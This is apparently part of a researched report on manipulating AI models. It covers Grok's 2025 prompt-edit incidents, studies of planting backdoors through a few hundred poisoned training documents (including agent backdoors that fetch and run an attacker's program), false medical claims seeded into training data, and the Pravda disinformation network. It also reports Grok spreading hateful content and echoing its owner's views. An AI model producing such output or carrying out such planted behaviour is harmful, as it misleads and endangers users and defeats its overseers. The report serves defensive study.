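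xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had got around the company's review process. VentureBeat, which printed the statement in full, noted that xAI gave no name and did not explain exactly what had changed. It could not tell whether this was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's protest or an experiment that went wrong. Musk had often promoted similar claims about South Africa, which made people suspect him, but that is not evidence that he made or ordered the change.

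Grok's replies about its own instructions are poor evidence too. It gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it said was the altered prompt, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warns that chatbots invent such things. Two computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media also suspected that the prompt had been edited, because that is the quickest way to change a chatbot's output if side effects don't matter. Their view supports xAI's account of how the change happened but doesn't identify who made it.

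The next day, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this was a side effect of the same edit, which reportedly told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives". But that quoted wording comes from the text that Grok gave Tufekci.

### The July posts and two possible causes

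On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI updated Grok that weekend with instructions not to avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. On Tuesday 8 July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and made insinuations about a stranger's Jewish surname. Neo-Nazi accounts were goading it, but it made some of the Nazi references without being asked to. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction that day.

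xAI's explanation, published on the Friday night, blamed a different change. The statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), dates the fault to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. An update to "an upstream code path" had brought a set of obsolete instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI said the fault was independent of the language model itself, meaning that it lay in the surrounding software.

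The old instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, to be engaging and not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people. xAI identified these instructions through ablations, tests that remove or change one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour persists. The company said the instructions had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. If a thread was already hateful, Grok tended to continue in the same way.

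On this account, X users influenced Grok much as a web page influences a chatbot through retrieval, so this was not data poisoning.

The timing gives xAI's explanation some support. The "politically incorrect" line was in place by 6 July, but the hostile posts came on 8 July, after the upstream update. Since xAI withdrew both sets of instructions within hours of each other, outsiders can't separate their effects. They also can't repeat xAI's ablations without access to the system that was running that night.

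The weights mattered too, even if they hadn't changed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models first learn from unfiltered online text and that the new instructions seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic parts of it. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact (2025) that Grok had learned partly from X posts and that a single sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers. xAI may be right about what changed in July, but its explanation doesn't cover why Grok could write such posts at all.

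### Did xAI's remedies work?

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to invite comments on every change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from editing the prompts without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Because xAI had published Grok's prompts, outsiders could test them independently. The Decoder reports that *The New York Times* used prompts from different times to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to judge under the May prompt, saying that it lacked "neutral statistics", but answered under the July prompt. The newspaper concluded that xAI had systematically pushed Grok's answers to the right.

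Such a test can isolate the effect of the wording if the model stays the same. But it reproduces the chatbot that people used on X only if the published prompt was complete and the surrounding software added nothing. According to xAI, a coding error in July caused the software to add obsolete instructions, which nobody could have discovered by reading a public file of the intended prompt.

Stricter review would not have helped much in July either. Such review is meant to stop an employee from acting alone, but the "politically incorrect" instruction appears to have been company policy, and xAI described the upstream change as an ordinary update. Reviewers can approve a harmless-looking sentence such as "Reply to the post just like a human" without foreseeing how it will affect replies in a neo-Nazi thread. Testing the new prompt on hostile threads before release would be more likely to reveal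 the problem.

Monitoring at best reduced the damage. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. Since the update was live for 16 hours, Grok must have kept running until about 3 p.m.

After the July incident, xAI removed the obsolete code and published a new prompt, which allowed readers to see its instructions and object to them. The Decoder reports that the prompt still included instructions for Grok to assume bias in the media and on X, and to trust its own "knowledge and values".

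Later that month, xAI described two faults in a new version, Grok 4 (quoted in Willison, 2025). When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it reasoned that it had none and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The second fault could have occurred without any instruction to agree with Musk. xAI adjusted the prompt in both cases and shared the changes on GitHub.

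A chatbot's answers can also change while its prompt stays the same. In April 2025, tests showed that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder inferred that the company might be using other controls, such as fine-tuning, but different search results or a routine model update could also have had this effect. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about such controls.

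In November 2025, Grok claimed that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, treats this as an unexpected result of imposing an ideology on a model, but offers no evidence of how it happened. An instruction in the prompt, a search result or fine-tuning could each produce such flattery. Publishing the prompt would reveal only the instruction. It would not reveal a political slant trained into the weights, which some suspect in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

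## Backdoors planted with a few hundred training documents

An outsider may need only about 250 documents to plant a backdoor in a large language model, even one that learns from hundreds of billions of tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported this for a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a much more dangerous backdoor, but they used hundreds of times as much poison. Both teams put the poison into the training data themselves, so neither tested whether an attacker could get it through a developer's data collection and filtering.

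Earlier researchers usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) set it at 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are safer because they learn from more text, so the attacker has to write more. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

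Zhang and colleagues had already found that an attack that makes a model produce gibberish could survive post-training when poisoned text made up only 0.001% of the 100 billion training tokens, or about a million tokens. But they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so they couldn't tell whether the attack depended on the percentage of poisoned text or the total amount.

### How the experiment measured gibberish

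Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a widely used ratio, so the largest got over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random through this text. Each poison document contained some ordinary writing, the trigger and a run of random tokens.

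They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations of model size, data size and number of poison documents. They trained three models for each combination, with different random starting conditions, for a total of 72.

The researchers chose a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish partly because they could test for it as soon as pretraining ended. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to study. A model fresh from pretraining will continue a harmful text anyway, so the backdoor only becomes visible after safety training has taught the model to refuse.

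The measure of gibberish was perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that a language model considers improbable. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the standard definition is:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20, the same as for a random pick from 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent text and high for random tokens.

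The team gave each model the openings of 300 ordinary texts, both with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the writing had visibly deteriorated by that point.

### Success with 250 documents and failure with 100

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poison documents but at none with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

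The effect differed between model sizes. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the final increase in perplexity with 250 poisoned documents was about 240 for the smallest model and 400 to 500 for the two largest. The effect was therefore weakest in the model with the highest percentage of poisoned documents, contrary to the assumption that a higher percentage has a stronger effect. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

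The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poison documents in each run. In the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity rose sharply after 150 to 250 of them, whether the model was trained on half, the usual or twice the usual amount of clean text. In the two largest models, the rise began after 100 to 125. "Near-constant" therefore means within a factor of about two, which is small compared with the 20-fold difference in the amount of clean text.

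### Why the number could matter more than the share

Souly and colleagues suggest that, to learn a backdoor, a model has to go through a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned documents. In each step, the training program adjusts the weights once for a whole batch of documents.

Suppose a training run has 100,000 batches, and an attacker's 250 documents are scattered among them at random. Hardly any of the documents will share a batch, so about 250 training steps will push the weights towards the backdoor. If the developer doubles the amount of clean text, and with it the number of batches, the poisoned share of the data roughly halves, but about 250 steps will still push the weights towards the backdoor.

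The clean text between the poisoned documents almost never contains the trigger, so training on it probably does little to undo the backdoor, though in principle it could. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the dilution.

The researchers tested the idea of successive steps only indirectly, with a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on various mixtures of clean and poisoned text. The attack success rate is the share of tests with the trigger in which the planted behaviour appears. It was about the same in all runs that had seen the same number of poison samples, although the share of poison ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

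The exception occurred when the team packed many poison samples into one batch. The model then needed more samples in total, as one would expect if the number of steps is what counts. A real attacker's documents would rarely be packed so tightly, so this exception matters more for explaining the effect than for assessing the threat.

Share still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained with and without corrupted text and measured their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase $\Delta$ grew with the share of poison $\varepsilon$ roughly as a power law:

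$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The values of $C$ and $a$ changed with model size and training length. The contrast with backdoors makes sense, because clean text works against general sabotage on ordinary inputs but hardly covers the input that triggers a backdoor.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

A dishonest contractor might supply poisoned examples for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team raised the total number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

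They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poison examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at each of three dataset sizes. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

For the Llama experiments, they fitted a formula to the success rate $S$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poison examples:

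$$S=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

The formula gives a success rate of 61% for 20 poison examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 49% in a dataset of 100,000. For 50 poison examples, it gives about 86% in both. Extra clean data therefore helps a little when the attacker has barely enough poison examples, and hardly at all when the attacker has more. The formula only summarizes these runs, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

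The number of poisoned examples required also depends on how the developer trains the model. With the smallest GPT-3.5 dataset, the number rose from 20 to 90 as the team reduced the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. A developer screening data therefore could not rely on 250 as a safety limit.

### Does clean training remove the backdoor?

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued this training for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor's success rate fell at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They had too few runs to find a general rule for how the mixing method affected the speed of the decline.

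In one run, training on clean data also made the backdoor more precise. The poisoned model at first reacted to some phrases that resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped. This helps the attacker because a tester is then less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

Clean fine-tuning could be more effective. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

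The team also imitated safety training by teaching the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. This brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in Pythia, and 100 examples were enough to bring it below 30% in GPT-3.5. These examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does may not have any that do.

The 72 models in the main experiment did not go through post-training, so the experiment shows that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but not that the backdoor would remain in a publicly released model. Gibberish is also a fairly harmless output, and 13 billion parameters is modest for a language model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

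The company also doubts that the finding helps attackers much. It argues that their main difficulty was always getting any text into the training data, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. This is a fair point about the amount of poison. But if Souly and colleagues are right that a model must see the poison over several successive training steps, a longer page would help only when the training program split its text across several batches.

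### A harmful backdoor in a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues tested a harmful behaviour and put their models through complete post-training. They built command-line agents, which are language models whose output a computer runs as commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

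The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 design, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages. The models learned first from sample answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which they attempted command-line tasks and a program scored the results.

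The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was a naturally occurring trigger, any file path that included a certain company's name. An employee of that company could set off the backdoor with an ordinary request, so the attacker would have nothing more to do after poisoning the training data.

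The table gives the attack success rates after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three runs. In the columns for 32 attempts, a request counts as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

| Parameters | Natural trigger, 32 attempts | Natural trigger, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
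| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

For the natural trigger over 32 attempts, results for the three models with 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Results for the largest models varied less, from 87.9% to 96.7%.

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 attempts because an agent in use would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. But such a figure can make a weak backdoor look strong. If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be:

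$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

If attempts are independent, a backdoor that works only about 8% of the time has a 92.7% chance of working at least once in 32 attempts. The actual rate for a single attempt was 50.9%, so the backdoor was much stronger than the 32-attempt figure alone shows.

The two figures also show that the backdoor worked much better on some requests than on others. If every attempt had a 50.9% chance of success, at least one success in 32 attempts would be practically certain, but 7.3% of requests never produced the command. The rare string's results were even more uneven. It worked at least once on about a tenth of requests, and on those the agent issued the command in about 17% of attempts.

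The experiment counted malicious commands in the agents' output. Another language model checked a sample of the commands the agents produced in response to the natural trigger, and rated 98.5% of them as able to run as written. Any damage would depend on the safeguards around the agent.

### What post-training and ordinary tests missed

Clean post-training strengthened this backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the natural trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts averaged 30.2% after pretraining, and was only 1.3% in one of the three runs. It rose to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and stayed about the same through the other two stages. Hu and colleagues explain that a newly pretrained model has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. A developer who tested the model before post-training could easily conclude that it was safe.

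Clean training had a different effect on the software-engineering agents tested in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). Clean fine-tuning greatly reduced how often the backdoors worked, but later reinforcement learning could preserve the backdoor behavior that remained.

Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they gave exactly the right command on 11.5% of test tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. They never issued the malicious command on those tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string requests with the trigger removed.

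The poison's effect depended heavily on its form. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, and others presented the link between trigger and command as fact in ordinary prose. With the natural trigger, the largest models reached 92.7% after learning from the prose but only 3.2% after learning from the conversations. Hu and colleagues think clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but does not remove a false belief, though they did not test this explanation directly. If they are right, a filter that looks for chat transcripts in web text would catch only the less effective kind of poison.

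### How much poison the agent backdoor needed

In a set of 100 billion training tokens, 0.1% is 100 million, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used to make models produce gibberish. The documents in the agent experiment were short, so 100 million tokens is roughly half a million of them.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with one run for each setting. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% in every model they tested. Comparing this with the gibberish experiment is not quite fair, because Hu and colleagues' 250 documents contained only about 50,000 tokens. Their test with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a closer match. With that amount, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests over 32 attempts in the largest model. The natural trigger did not work at all in the two smaller models, and the team did not report testing it in the largest.

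A few hundred thousand tokens of poisoned text can make a model write gibberish after a trigger, but have not made an agent reliably run an attacker's program. This may be partly because running a program is a more complicated behaviour than writing gibberish, and partly because the agents, unlike the gibberish models, went through post-training.

It is also unclear whether the agent backdoor depends on the number of poison documents or on their share of the training data. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger into the training data of each of the three model sizes, and gave the larger models more clean text. The success rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. These results fit neither explanation, and with only one run per model size, they may be mostly noise.

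### Does a larger model resist poisoning better?

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poison documents fixed while increasing both the size of the model and the amount of clean data, and the attack worked about equally well across model sizes. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues changed only the size of the model, training each one on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison. The attack became more successful as the models grew.

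Together, these studies are good evidence that size alone does not protect a model from backdoors, but they do not show that a few hundred documents could plant a harmful backdoor in a leading commercial model. Hu and colleagues expect such models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, but their largest model has only 4 billion parameters, and they could not afford to test the prediction.

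In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets containing up to 2% poisoned data. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour, although the Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend. They call their evidence on backdoors suggestive but inconclusive.

A planted preference that needs no trigger may behave differently from a triggered backdoor. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a competitor. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data shifted the preference by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that shift remained in the smallest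 model and 2.6 in the largest.

This matters for bias, because an attacker who wants to slant a chatbot's answers for everyone would not hide the slant behind a trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning may remove such a slant more easily than it removes a backdoor, since it trains the model on the kind of input the slant affects. But Graf and colleagues used very small models. Zhang and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, also with 0.1% poison, and found that planted preferences and false facts still had a measurable effect after post-training.

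## False medical claims in a language model's training data

If a language model learns a false claim about a drug or an operation in training, it may repeat the claim to anyone who asks about the subject, even without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted such claims in the training data of small language models. With false medical text in 0.001% of the data, a model gave harmful answers more often than a clean one but did about as well on standard medical tests.

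The paper's supplement describes only models that the team trained itself, with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters. However, NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where team leader Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon, says that the researchers targeted popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

### Medical text that nobody had vetted

The team used The Pile, a public dataset of 22 smaller collections. They called a collection "vulnerable" if it included material that had not gone through peer review, expert moderation or similar checks, and "stable" otherwise. Seven were vulnerable, including pages from the open web, GitHub files and user-uploaded YouTube subtitles.

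They then counted exact matches for a list of medical terms in each collection. Most came from two stable collections of biomedical papers and abstracts, but a significant share came from the open web. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, and the names of particular medicines were among the rarest.

Some of the labels Alber and colleagues assigned are debatable. They counted Wikipedia as stable because its editors usually remove false claims, though they concede that a well-timed edit could get into a copy of the site before anyone corrected it. They also counted Books3 as stable, although it came from a file-sharing library that relied on users' votes for moderation.

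Graf and colleagues point out that planted text can also enter training data through comment sections and other public discussion spaces on other people's web pages. They developed a method for estimating how much planted text survives web crawling and a developer's filtering. Alber and colleagues bypassed crawling and filtering by putting the false text directly into the training data.

### How the team planted the claims and judged the harm

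The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 50,000 fake medical articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. One fabricated study concerned the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthetic. During training, the program drew a set proportion of its text from these articles instead of The Pile.

Seven models had 1.3 billion parameters and were each trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One was trained on clean data, and the other six on data that was 0.5% or 1% poisoned. The 4-billion-parameter models were trained on 104.7 billion tokens, with poisoned shares as low as 0.001%. The poisoning targeted subjects in general medicine, medications and neurosurgery, and in some experiments only vaccines.

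To test a model, the team gave it the start of a sentence about the symptoms, risks or treatment of a medical condition and let it continue. Clinicians reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages for potential harm, without knowing which model had written them.

The lowest level of poison with a statistically significant effect was 0.001%, at which the model gave 4.8% more harmful answers than the clean model. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the attack took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. That number of articles is roughly consistent with the poison level, since 0.001% of 104.7 billion tokens is about a million tokens, or some 1,700 articles of average length.

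The physician Babatunde Carew, who summarised the study for other doctors, gives a P value of 0.038. If the poison had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 4% of the time. That is just under the usual 5% limit, so the evidence at this level of poisoning is thin. Two models trained on the same data can also differ by chance, so training several poisoned and several clean models would be a better check than judging more passages. Carew adds that the team used only one training dataset.

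### True text competes with false text

The million false tokens were 0.001% of the training data but a much larger share of the text on the few subjects they covered, because most of The Pile is not about medicine. Training on the true text about those subjects also shifts the model's weights in the opposite direction. Little of the training data counteracts a backdoor in this way, which may be why 250 documents were enough to make a model write gibberish.

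In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text that contained only true and false versions of a small set of facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were.

The share of unclear answers changed little, so the false answer mostly replaced the true one rather than just making the models less certain. Concrete, frequently mentioned facts shifted more than specialised ones, which is some evidence that obscure facts are not the easiest to overwrite. But no web crawl would concentrate on a few facts as this training data did.

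*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* covers models as large as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. There too, harmful medical advice increased with the share of poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data.

### Why medical exams missed the poison

Alber and colleagues gave their models five medical tests, including MedQA, which uses questions from professional medical exams. They averaged the results over different orders of the answer options, because language models tend to favour options in certain positions. The poisoned models scored about the same as the clean ones.

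Medical exams can miss this kind of poisoning because they cover the whole of medicine, while the poisoned data concerned only a few subjects. MedQA has 1,273 English test questions. If ten of them were about a poisoned subject and the model went from answering all ten correctly to answering none, its score would fall by 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the ordinary sampling error of more than one point. Multiple-choice questions also don't test free writing, in which a model can add a false claim that nobody asked about. Finally, models this small may do so badly on medical exams that poisoning could not lower their scores much.

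*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, scored close to its clean versions on medical benchmarks after fine-tuning on poisoned data, so size does not fully explain the problem. Someone with access to a model's weights can get a similar result without poisoning any data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), researchers inserted false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of the weights, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks.

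A model's test score can also fall for reasons other than false claims in its training data. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open-weight model, on false statements about the spleen. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general test with 14,042 questions, fell by 8 percentage points. Training on true statements about the spleen lowered accuracy by almost as much, leaving the two versions 0.2 points apart. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the extra training itself, not from the falsity of the statements.

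A tester who suspects a particular falsehood can ask the model about it directly, but a correct answer does not rule out that the falsehood affects the model's other answers. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities, then used the models' yes-or-no answers to choose a country's capital from eight cards. In one experiment, each of two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 card choices that switched from the true capital to the planted one in the first model, and 12 of 18 in the second.

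By analogy, a model might correctly name a drug's main danger and still give advice that ignores it. However, about 21% of the training text in that experiment was false, far more than an outsider could expect to plant in pretraining data.

### Checking answers against a graph of medical relations

Alber and colleagues' safeguard checks a model's answers rather than the model itself. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triplet of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". They used a trimmed version of BIOS, a graph that an algorithm had compiled from biomedical papers and abstracts, with 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets left after trimming.

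GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer and rewrites them as triplets. MedCPT, a small language model, then converts each term into a list of 768 numbers, and terms with similar meanings get similar lists. The checking program uses these lists to find the closest terms in the graph, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". The program passes a claim if its matched triplet is in the graph and otherwise flags the claim as potentially harmful.

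Negative claims require another step because the graph mostly records positive relations. For the claim "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the program looks up "aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke" and finds no match. It then reverses the result and correctly accepts the claim.

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful passages that the program flags, and here it was 91.9%. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are harmful, which was 80.3%. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

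$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times0.803\times0.919}{0.803+0.919}\approx0.857$$

The program has a serious problem with false alarms that these scores do not show. Combined with its overall accuracy of 78.1%, the scores imply that about 715 of every 1,000 test passages were harmful. The program caught 657 of those and missed 58, but it flagged 161 of the 285 harmless passages, or 56%. If only a tenth of a chatbot's answers were harmful, the same error rates would make about 85% of the flags false alarms.

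Gaps in the graph probably cause many of these false alarms. The team also tried UMLS, a US government database that links medical vocabularies but has few relations other than synonyms. Sensitivity rose to 94.5%, but only because the program flagged almost everything, including about 92% of the harmless passages by the same calculation. The lookup itself was 99.4% accurate on true triplets taken from the graph and false ones made by shuffling them, though this test could not reveal missing relations.

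A genuine new finding will therefore fail the check until someone adds it to the graph. Because of the reversal step, the program will also accept a false claim that a new drug doesn't work if the graph does not yet record that the drug treats the disease. A triplet has no place for a dose, so an answer could recommend the right drug in a dangerous amount and pass. An answer that leaves out an essential warning may contain no false claim. Forged papers could also put false relations into the graph, since an algorithm compiles it from the published literature.

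NYU Langone says the safeguard is easy to run on consumer-grade hardware, but the tested version relied on GPT-4, which runs on OpenAI's servers, to extract the claims.

### Attempts to repair a poisoned model

Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies on their 4-billion-parameter models. They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts with each prompt, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful answers.

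This is weak evidence against the remedies, because the models had no training in following instructions or using supplied documents. The team also tested the first two remedies on the model with 0.001% poison. There was a rise of only 4.8% to remove, so a modest sample could easily miss a real improvement.

Training on the correct facts may help, but Tian and Rizoiu found that it can fix a model's direct answers without fixing the decisions that depend on them. In one version of their experiment, they replaced true capitals with false ones in the training text. After further training on the true capitals, the poisoned models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. When they had to use that fact to choose a card, they chose the right one only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 88.4% for clean models given the same extra training.

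When the researchers added the false statements alongside the true ones, the corrected models chose the right card 82.7% of the time. This second version is closer to web poisoning, because an outsider can usually add text but can't delete what others have written.

### Falsehoods that arrive with the question

A chatbot can also repeat a false medical claim that was not in its training data. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. At least one of the preprints stated that it was entirely made up.

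Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April of that year, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were presenting the invented disease as real. Only a few months had passed, which suggests that at least some of the chatbots found the texts through web search, but the experiment did not distinguish between web search and training data as the source.

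A false medical claim can also come from the user's message. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study that tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts. The models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions.

The review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents, attacks at the point of use are often more pressing than data poisoning. That seems right for an attacker who wants to act quickly, because such attacks don't have to wait for the next training run.

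The graph check examines only the finished answer, so a hospital could use it against falsehoods from either source. It might miss bixonimania, though, because the program looks for the closest term in the graph and could match the invented disease to a real eye condition.

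## The Pravda network and whether planted web pages reach chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Chatbots have cited its pages and repeated some of its false claims, apparently after finding the pages through web search. A public archive that supplies training text to many developers also holds a growing number of these pages, but there is no direct evidence yet that they have changed what any model learned.

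### Millions of articles and few readers

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first described the network in February 2024. It named TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, as the administrator. The sites copy all their stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translate them automatically and post them under site names that suggest local news outlets. By early 2025 they targeted 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation.

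The often-quoted figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024 goes back to the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). This US nonprofit counted 2,134 articles on ten randomly chosen sites, each over 48 hours in early 2025, and scaled the result up to 97 sites and a whole year. The figure is therefore an estimate, not a count of articles published in 2024. A single Serbian-language site published more than half of the sampled articles. However, the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten others together. The true rate may therefore be well above 3.6 million a year, though many of the articles are copies of each other.

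Few people read the Pravda network's sites. The one aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. By comparison, NewsGuard cites an estimate that the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, has 14.4 million monthly visitors.

### The case for "LLM grooming"

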